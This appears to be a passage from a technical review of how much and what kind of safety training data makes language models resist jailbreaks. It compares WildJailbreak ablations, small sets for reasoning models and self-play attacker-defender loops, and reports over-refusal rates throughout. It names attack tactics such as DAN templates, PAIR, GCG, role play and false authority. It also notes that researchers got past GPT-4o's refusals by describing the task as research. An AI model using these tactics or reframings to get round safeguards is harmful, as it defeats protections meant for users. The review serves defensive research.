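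Small differences between rows mean little, since each row comes from one training run. With 40,000 examples, the DAN rate was 12.3% here but 21.7% when the researchers used all 300,000 general examples. Dilution by general data doesn't easily explain that gap, because a model trained on the full mix with 120,000 WildJailbreak examples had a rate of 25.0%, even though safety data made up a larger share of its training. General ability showed no trend, with MT-Bench scores ranging from 5.86 to 6.24 across the samples, compared with 6.08 for the model without safety data.

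The curve also suggests that gaps in a corpus's coverage of tactic pairs are not what limits these models. If the program chose each of the 500 tactic clusters equally often, the 500 adversarial harmful prompts in the smallest sample contained less than 4% of the possible pairs, the 15,000 in the largest about 67%, and the 50,000 in the main model's data about 98%. Most of the same-generator gain therefore came before the data covered more than a small share of the pairs, and the DAN rate did not improve as coverage rose from about 67% to about 98%.

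### Plain and disguised examples separately

The researchers repeated the series using only vanilla examples and then only adversarial ones, with half of the examples harmful in both cases. The 60,000-example mix contains 30,000 of each kind, so it can be compared directly with the two single-kind samples of 30,000.

| Safety data added to 150,000 general examples | Plain HarmBench requests | New WildJailbreak prompts | DAN templates |
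|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| 30,000 vanilla | 2.5% | 58.4% | 50.3% |
| 30,000 adversarial | 23.9% | 4.3% | 18.0% |
| Both | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The disguised examples provided most of the protection against DAN, lowering its ASR by 57 points on their own, compared with 24 points for the plain ones. The main model's resistance to DAN templates is therefore unlikely to come mostly from learning to refuse the plain requests inside them.

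Extra vanilla data did little against disguised requests. Going from 2,000 to 60,000 vanilla examples lowered the attack success rate on new WildJailbreak prompts only from 64.0% to 57.0%. Extra adversarial data did help with plain requests, but slowly. Over the same range, it lowered their attack success rate from 32.1% to 15.7%.

The model refused 96% of elaborate jailbreaks but still complied with 24% of plain harmful requests. This result fits local learning better than the coverage view, which holds that training on disguised requests teaches a model to find the request behind the disguise. If that were so, plain requests should be the easiest to refuse. But they are short and direct, unlike anything in the adversarial set, and the model had learned to refuse only some of them.

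### Removing parts of the dataset

A further set of models used all 300,000 general examples and left out one or more parts of WildJailbreak.

| Parts used | Plain HarmBench, ASR | New WildJailbreak prompts, ASR | DAN, ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Vanilla only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
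| Vanilla harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |

The model with the lowest ASR on new WildJailbreak prompts, 0.2%, also refused more than half of the harmless ones. Measuring over-refusal with XSTest alone would have missed this problem, because the model refused only 10.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, three more out of 250 than the model trained on all four parts. The general examples probably kept it helpful with ordinary questions, but few of them looked like jailbreaks.

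The vanilla benign examples had a smaller effect. Without them, a model trained on vanilla data refused 26 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts instead of 16.

### Why harmless examples reduced harmful replies

Adding harmless jailbreak-like prompts, all paired with helpful answers, to the training data made the model much harder to jailbreak with DAN prompts but slightly easier with new WildJailbreak prompts. The model trained on adversarial harmful prompts alone gave harmful replies to 44.3% of the DAN prompts (133 of 300), and adding the harmless ones cut this to 16.0% (48 of 300). When the training data included vanilla prompts too, adding the harmless parts lowered the DAN rate from 36.7% to 14.0%. On the WildJailbreak prompts, the attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 2.5%, as one would expect from training on helpful answers to jailbreak-like prompts.

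Training set size is unlikely to explain this result, although *WildTeaming at Scale* does not give the sizes of the sets compared. The main run used 50,000 examples from each part, so if the researchers simply dropped parts, the harmful-only set had 50,000 examples and the full adversarial set had 100,000. In the scaling experiment, an adversarial set of 50,000, half harmful and half harmless, gave a DAN rate of 9.0%. Even a set of 4,000 gave 37.3%, which is better than the harmful-only result, with perhaps 25 times fewer harmful examples. The models in the scaling experiment had only half the general data, but this gave them no obvious advantage, since without safety data the half-size mix had a higher DAN rate than the full one.

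The most natural explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. In the harmful-only set, every prompt that reads like a jailbreak written by GPT-4 or Mixtral is followed by a refusal, and the researchers had filtered refusals out of the general data, so a model can do well by refusing anything in that style. It will then refuse new prompts from the same generator, harmful or not, and have little protection against DAN templates, which people wrote in a different style. Once half the prompts in that style have helpful answers, the shortcut stops working and the model has to pay more attention to the request, which also helps against DAN. This account makes the harmless examples part of the defence, and supporters of coverage and of local learning could both accept it.

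The shortcut cannot be the full explanation, since the harmful-only model still answered 45% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The effect is also absent on JailbreakTrigger, the other outside collection, where the harmful-only model refused 80.5% of prompts and the other adversarial model refused 80.0%.

But that test counts refusals, and the DAN test counts harmful replies. The harmless examples may have taught the model to play along with a story or persona without supplying anything dangerous, which would lower ASR without raising the refusal rate. Reading the replies to the DAN prompts would show whether this happened. Researchers could check for the shortcut by putting harmless requests into DAN templates. If the harmful-only model learned to react to the generator's style, it should answer most of them.

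### Why 1,200 or 3,000 examples can look sufficient

Rainbow Teaming's 1,200 examples cut the attack success rate (ASR) on held-out archives from 92% to 0.3%. This result is much easier to reconcile with a recommendation of 60,000 examples if one counts only adversarial harmful prompts. The smallest WildJailbreak sample had about 500 of these, fewer than half as many as Rainbow Teaming, and still lowered ASR on attacks from the same generator by 63 percentage points.

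The starting model probably accounts for much of the remaining difference, since Llama 2-chat could already refuse and the WildJailbreak models began with no safety training.

The tests also differ. Rainbow Teaming's 0.3% was measured on attacks from the same generator as its training data, and WildJailbreak also needed little data on this kind of test. Its larger samples mattered more for outside attacks, where TRIDENT's 3,000 examples did not reach low rates either. The model trained on them had an ASR of 20% on DAN and 19% on JailbreakV, even though its base model was stronger and the judge counted only the most harmful replies.

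Larger samples can also reduce over-refusal, which Rainbow Teaming did not test in its ten attack styles. In the WildJailbreak series, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 60,000 examples lowered the refusal rate on harmless adversarial prompts from 8.8% to 3.2% (from 22 to 8 of 250 prompts). ASR alone does not measure this improvement.

### Over-refusal in newer models

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak to two instruction-tuned Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. They sampled 64 replies to each prompt from each model, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each reply was harmful. The 8B model never gave a harmful reply to 2,607 of the prompts, and only 1,150 prompts led to one at least 10% of the time. A model that has already had safety training therefore has much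 less to learn from WildJailbreak than the dataset's size suggests.

The researchers kept the jailbreak prompts that worked only some of the time and paired each with one of the model's own safe replies. They trained on the hardest half, about 1,200 prompts. In other runs, they alternated harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless adversarial ones, which the model had answered helpfully at least once in four tries. The combined scores below come from applying the 2024 formula to their results.

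| Model and training data | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 83% |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 57% |
| 8B, hardest half with harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 73% |
| 8B, random half with harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 81% |
| 3B, no further training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 83% |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 54% |
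| 3B, hardest half with harmless prompts | 3.4% | 66.2% | 65% |
| 3B, random half with harmless prompts | 6.8% | 52.4% | 70% |

Every kind of training on harmful prompts lowered ASR but worsened the model's combined score. The trained models refused more harmless prompts, both odd-looking and plain. A developer might reasonably care less about refusals of the odd-looking ones than about harmful replies, since ordinary users seldom write such prompts. On the 8B model, refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0% after training on the hardest half, and to 14.3% with harmless prompts mixed in.

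The mixed and unmixed models were trained on the same harmful prompts in the same order, so the design isolates the effect of the harmless prompts well. Adding harmless prompts clearly reduced over-refusal but raised ASR by two to six points. Choosing the hardest prompts instead of a random half reduced harmful replies but increased false refusals.

For the 8B model on WildGuardMix, a related collection of adversarial prompts, ASR after mixing was not well below the original model's, although Gupta and colleagues write that it was on all three of their safety tests. It was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with harmless prompts, and 4.4% with the random half. Training on plain harmless prompts alone raised it to 5.0%, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened some of the model's original safety, and the harmful examples had to make up for that loss.

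These models refused far more harmless prompts than the 2024 models did, even when half their training data was harmless. The most likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues used no general data, whereas even the smallest WildJailbreak sample came with 150,000 ordinary examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found that training on past-tense refusals caused much more over-refusal as the number of ordinary conversations fell. Comparisons of safety set sizes should therefore also consider what else the models were trained on.

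### Small sets and reasoning models

Later studies support the first part of the 2024 result, that a few hundred or a few thousand examples produce most of the gain on similar attacks. None appears to have repeated the experiment across the full range of dataset sizes on a newer model while also testing for over-refusal, so it is unclear whether 10,000 or 60,000 examples would still be worth adding.

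Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They took two models that had learned to reason step by step from DeepSeek's R1 and trained them on 40,000 WildJailbreak examples and on smaller selections. They chose the smallest set with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal state how likely it is to refuse. While a model reasoned about a harmful request, the estimate often stayed high, then dropped sharply just before the answer. They picked the 700 examples with the largest drops.

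| Training examples | WildJailbreak ASR, 8B model | WildJailbreak ASR, 7B model | Plain JailbreakBench requests, 8B | Plain JailbreakBench requests, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| 700, chosen by probe | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 5,600, chosen by a safety classifier | 6.5% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 40,000 (all) | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Yin and colleagues describe a "less-is-more" effect, calling the results with 700 examples comparable to those with the full set. The smaller set was nearly as good, but WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded three to six times as often with it. It also reduced general ability less. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the 7B model's score fell from 45.4% to 44.7% with 700 examples and to 42.9% with all 40,000.

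The baselines don't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much the probe helps. Judging by the 2024 curve, a random sample of that size would probably do fairly well too. The tests also don't measure over-refusal, which Gupta and colleagues found to be the main drawback of a small set.

The probe results suggest why a small training set can be effective. If a model already recognises a harmful request while reasoning, training only has to restore a refusal that is suppressed at the end. Yin and colleagues found that switching off about 3% of the attention heads, the ones that most strongly suppressed refusal, brought ASR below 10% without any training.

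Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tested very small sets by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on ordinary instructions plus 50 to 100 jailbreaks from published papers, then trying about 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. With 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks the model explicitly refused 125 prompts, with 60 it refused 376, and with 100 it refused 461. Choosing jailbreaks that differed most in the model's internal representations added at most 37 refusals. At this scale, adding a few examples increases refusals far more than careful selection does, although the count excludes safe replies that weren't outright refusals.

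For reasoning models, the replies may matter as much as the number of prompts. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three 7B models, including one trained on the 1,000 safety examples in *STAR-1* (2025).

| Safety data | PAIR attacks, ASR | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 42.0% | 34.0% |
| RealSafe-R1, 15,000 examples | 8.0% | 36.0% |
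| The paper's own set, 1,000 examples with revised reasoning | 12.0% | 6.7% |

Comparing STAR-1 with RealSafe-R1 suggests that more data helps against an adaptive attack but does not reduce over-refusal. A third model came close to RealSafe-R1 on PAIR with a fifteenth of the data. However, it complied with 4% of plain harmful requests, while STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 refused all of them.

The third model's low over-refusal rate also needs some caution, because that model may have trained on questions very similar to the test questions, while the others apparently did not. The paper's benign training data consists of 100 XSTest prompts, and the 6.7% rate is consistent with ten refusals among the remaining 150 safe prompts.

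Safety datasets of similar size can contain very different replies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes DirectRefusal, a set of 1,000 examples that all replace the reasoning with the same sentence saying the model should not answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also starts with 1,000 prompts, 400 of them from WildJailbreak, but collects four reasoned replies to each from R1. It then uses reinforcement learning on a mix with an adjustable share of harmful prompts. In its example of 2,000 prompts, 600 are harmful, 700 are ordinary requests, and 700 are harmless but look suspicious.

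## Fixed corpora compared with attacks regenerated during training

A fixed corpus doesn't change as the model learns. Once the model refuses most of the attacks in it, more examples of the same kind teach it little. Those who see jailbreaks as a moving target therefore think developers should keep attacking the current model and train it on the attacks that still succeed.

### What the loop changes

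Let $M_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds of training and $A_t$ the attacker, a program that writes jailbreaks. Each round collects the attacks that work and trains the model on them:

$$D_t=\{x\sim A_t : M_t \text{ replies harmfully to } x\},\qquad M_{t+1}=\mathrm{train}(M_t,\,D_t)$$

In most versions the attacker also learns from its successes, which gives $A_{t+1}$.

Suppose an attack generator uses role play in 90% of its prompts and false authority in 10%. After one round of training, the model resists all the role play but only half of the false authority. If a developer samples 1,000 more prompts from the same generator, the 900 that use role play all fail, and 50 of the 100 that use false authority succeed. Training on only those 50 targets the remaining weakness, but the developer has to generate 20 prompts to find each one, and the generator never tries new tactics. An attacker rewarded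 for success would shift towards false authority and might find new tactics.

The loop therefore selects attacks on the current model and lets the attacker learn. Experiments that make both changes at once cannot show which one helps.

### Three versions of the loop

In work on lifelong safety alignment, Wang and colleagues train an attacker and a defender in turn. They first had GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks such as past-tense rewriting, ciphers and DAN templates. GPT-4o's safety training interfered until they described the task as research or education. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, then applied the strategies to requests from a pool of 4,000. When an attack failed, the attacker analysed the failure and wrote a new version. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on its successful attacks twice per round.

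Llama 3 8B then wrote refusals to the successful attacks, and SFT trained the defender on these refusals along with ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts. Each round restarts from the original defender to limit forgetting. The final model therefore comes from one SFT run on attacks the loop had collected, and anyone with those attacks could train it without running the loop.

Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning and a single model that plays both roles. As attacker, the model rewrites a seed prompt, and as defender it replies. A safety classifier labels the rewritten prompt as harmful or harmless, and labels the reply for harm and for refusal. The main rewards are

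$$R_{\text{def}}=\pm r_{\text{harm}}\pm r_{\text{refusal}},\qquad R_{\text{att}}=-R_{\text{def}}$$

The first sign is positive if the reply is harmless. The second is positive if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, so the attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless prompt. Smaller rewards keep both roles to a set format and discourage the attacker from changing the seed's intent.

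AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains separate attacker and defender models. It rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or evades a harmless one. This replaces a zero-sum reward, under which the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish. A judge model compares two replies or two attacks at a time, and both models learn from its preferences through DPO.

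Both reinforcement-learning methods use only the plain harmful and plain harmless prompts from WildJailbreak as seeds. Self-RedTeam uses 26,000 of them. Its attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender sees the rest unchanged. This recreates WildJailbreak's four-part mix, but with an attacker that writes prompts during training in place of GPT-4 and Mixtral. AdvGame trains on about 80,000 plain prompts.

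### Results against the loop's own attacker

The first defender in the lifelong experiment was a Llama 3 8B model hardened with circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting (RR). Wang and colleagues tested each stage on 100 requests the attacker hadn't trained on. They made eight attacks per request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. They also tried the attacks on a model defended by latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave safely while its internal activations are disturbed.

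| Attacker | RR model | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | – | – | 39% |
| After round 1 | 73% | 4% | – | 57% |
| After round 2 | – | 9% | 7% | 60% |

Neither the RR model nor the LAT model had trained on a corpus of jailbreak tactics, so the 73% and 57% figures are not evidence of how a model trained on WildJailbreak would hold up against this attacker. The fall from 73% to 4% came from training the defender for the first time on a large set of disguised requests, and a fixed corpus might have achieved much of that reduction.

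The closest comparison for the 9% is the 39% from rerunning Rainbow Teaming, because in both cases the attacker had adapted to a model that had been through one round of training. By the earlier calculation, each attempt had become about 14 times less likely to work, compared with five times for Rainbow Teaming. However, the tests differ greatly in effort, since the 9% comes from eight attempts per request and the 39% from a search of 2,000 iterations.

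The final 7% rate comes from a weaker test, because the second-round defender had trained on this attacker's successes and the researchers did not retrain the attacker against that defender. The second round lowered the rate by only two requests in 100, which gives little support to the prediction that the loop's advantage grows with each round.

### Results against outside attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested five attack methods from outside the loop. The RR model already resisted four of them almost completely. The fifth, Simple Adaptive Attack, succeeded 100% of the time on the RR model, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. These figures come from a rule-based judge, while a language model judged that the RR model already resisted most of the attacks. RR can make a model produce unreadable text, which the rule-based judge may count as a successful attack, so part of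 the improvement may reflect clearer refusals.

AdvGame provides better evidence that gains extend beyond the training opponent. It tested Qwen 2.5 7B against PAIR, TAP (a tree-search relative of PAIR) and GCG's optimised strings, running each attack from scratch on every model. It also gave its own attacker ten attempts at each request.

| Attack on Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
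|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| DAN templates (not adaptive) | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |

Relative to the original rates, the AdvGame defender improved about as much against PAIR and TAP as against the AdvGame attacker. It improved less against GCG, which uses unreadable strings that attacker never learned to write.

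On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame cut PAIR's success rate from 42.5% to 9.1%, but DAN's only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Training made the model more resistant to an adaptive attacker but left it vulnerable to old, public templates. Supporters of the moving-target view expect the opposite. A developer could have included such templates in a fixed corpus.

Two research groups report different results for Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues report that it lowered the DAN rate on Qwen 2.5 7B from 39.0% to 22.2%. The AdvGame researchers tested the released model with GPT-4o as judge and found no change. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PAIR's success rate on this model fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, but X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

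### Does the attacker need to learn?

No published work compares Self-RedTeam or AdvGame with SFT on WildJailbreak's recombined prompts. The closest comparison for Self-RedTeam is with a model trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. The models in the last two rows of the table were also trained with SFT on 30,000 ordinary or harmless prompts, with replies from the original model, to preserve conversational ability.

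| Further training of Qwen 2.5 14B | WildJailbreak prompts, ASR | DAN, ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 0.8% | 36.9% |
| Static prompts | 51.4% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 21.0% |
| Static prompts + SFT | 50.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Self-play + SFT | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.1% | 38.1% |

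Liu and colleagues conclude that co-evolving the attacker and defender makes the defender more robust than training on static attacks does, but their description of the data suggests that the static set was the same 26,000 undisguised prompts. If so, only the self-play model was trained on jailbreak tactics, and a fixed set of disguised prompts might have helped as much. In the original WildJailbreak experiments, training on plain prompts alone did little against disguised ones. When training included the SFT examples, which a developer would need to keep the model useful, self-play had no advantage on DAN.

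AdvGame's ablations come closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's learning. In one ablation, the attacker learned the required output format but not how to write better jailbreaks. It still wrote new prompts throughout training, so it worked like the unchanged generator in the earlier example.

| Version of AdvGame on Qwen 2.5 7B | HarmBench jailbreaks | WildJailbreak prompts | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
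| Original model, no AdvGame | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Attacker doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of recent models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The version with a frozen attacker achieved 82% of the full method's gain on DAN, 87% on WildJailbreak and nearly all of it on HarmBench. Training the attacker mattered less than having the judge compare replies in pairs or generating training text from a moving average of recent versions of each model.

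A learning attacker therefore seems to help, but only modestly on these three tests. All of them use prompts written in advance, and the moving-target view predicts that a learning attacker helps least against such prompts. Running PAIR on the model trained with the frozen attacker would be a better test of that view.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, made a similar comparison at OpenAI using direct prompt injections, messages that try to override a developer's instructions. They trained defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained with self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. The result may not carry over to harmful requests, because success at prompt injection depends on whose instructions the model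 follows rather than on whether it recognises harm.

### Keeping the attacker varied

An attacker trained against a frozen model tends to repeat whatever works. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify attacks into the 35 seed tactics from WildTeaming. When only the attacker learned, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 4.6 instead of 1.9. That is still far fewer than the 500 tactic clusters WildJailbreak draws on by design, although the two counts use different categories.

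More varied attacks did not reliably produce a better defender. The version of self-play in which the model did not reason privately before writing produced the least varied attacks of all. Its defender did worse than the reasoning version's on DAN (8.2% against 4.0%) but better on HarmBench's jailbreaks (3.1% against 4.6%).

Wallace and colleagues found that self-play can also collapse. Attackers that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained one attacker against many defenders with different strengths, which forced it to look for each defender's weakness. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

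In the lifelong experiment, fictional scenarios and role play made up about 25% of successful strategies in the first round and under 5% in the second. The most common categories in the second round were technical, neutral language and indirect or hypothetical questions. These resemble two other large categories from the first round, technical or academic framing and indirect language. The defender had already trained on such attacks, so some of the remaining successes look like old tactics in new wording, as expected if learning is local.

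### Over-refusal and lost ability

The lifelong defender achieved low attack success rates but lost much of its usefulness. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports tests of the released model, and the table compares that model with the RR model it started from. The combined score uses the 2024 formula, which weights harmful replies and refusals of harmless prompts equally.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | Combined score | Arena-Hard |
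|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 6.9% | 51.6% | 71% | 22.1 |
| Lifelong defender | 0.1% | 88.8% | 56% | 4.4 |
| LAT | 5.8% | 32.0% | 81% | 20.7 |
| AdvGame (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.4% | 30.1% | 82% | 41.0 |

Arena-Hard measures the quality of replies to difficult user requests. The lifelong defender also refused 40.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 17.6% for RR, even though Wang and colleagues had included XSTest in its training data. Most of this damage did not show in their own evaluation, where the average over 11 general tests hardly changed (56.2 to 56.3) because gains in hate-speech detection and one programming test offset losses in mathematics (75.4 to 68.5) and instruction following (60.1 to 54.1).

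The likely cause is the mix of training examples. The loop collected only harmful jailbreaks, and the harmless prompts were ordinary conversations and XSTest questions. Models in WildJailbreak's ablations had the same problem when trained without harmless jailbreak-like prompts.

AdvGame trains its attacker to write harmless prompts that provoke refusals, but the method depends on the attacker's skill. The Qwen defender refused only 5.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, while the Llama defender refused 30.1%. AdvGame attributes the Llama defender's higher rate to its weaker attacker, which produced a smaller range of these prompts.

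### Costs and the case for fixed corpora

Running an attacker during training can take anywhere from a few GPU-hours to as much compute as a major training run. Liu and colleagues found that self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on static prompts. Their experiments usually took two to four hours on four H200 GPUs, or about 8 to 16 GPU-hours. AdvGame's runs used 16 H200s for up to 48 hours, or up to 768 GPU-hours. For every seed prompt, its models write two attacks and up to four replies, and the judge makes up to five decisions. GPT-Red's training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. SFT on a published corpus needs no attacker, judge or newly generated replies.

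A fixed corpus is also easier to inspect. Researchers can count its tactics, look for stock phrases and remove test prompts that overlap with it. They can also leave out one part and retrain, which is how they learned the value of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts. A live attacker writes different prompts on each run, so a change in the defender may be due to different attacks. Saving the attacks from every round would help, but each set would still reflect the weaknesses of the model being attacked.

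Chang and colleagues could trace their models' different weak points to pretraining only because every model was trained on the same safety examples. If the attacks had been regenerated against each model during training, each would have received different training data.

The two approaches also combine well. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. These attacks gave GPT-5.6 a recent corpus made by a strong attacker. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. Other changes between the models may have contributed, but the result suggests that the attacker and the released model need not be trained at the same time.

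A corpus can also supply prompts that a live attacker is too weak to write. The AdvGame paper suggests adding varied harmless prompts with a jailbreak's structure in that case. WildJailbreak contains such prompts, but AdvGame used none of them for training, so as to study the game on its own. Adding them to the Llama run would show whether they reduce its 30.1% refusal rate without making the model easier to attack.
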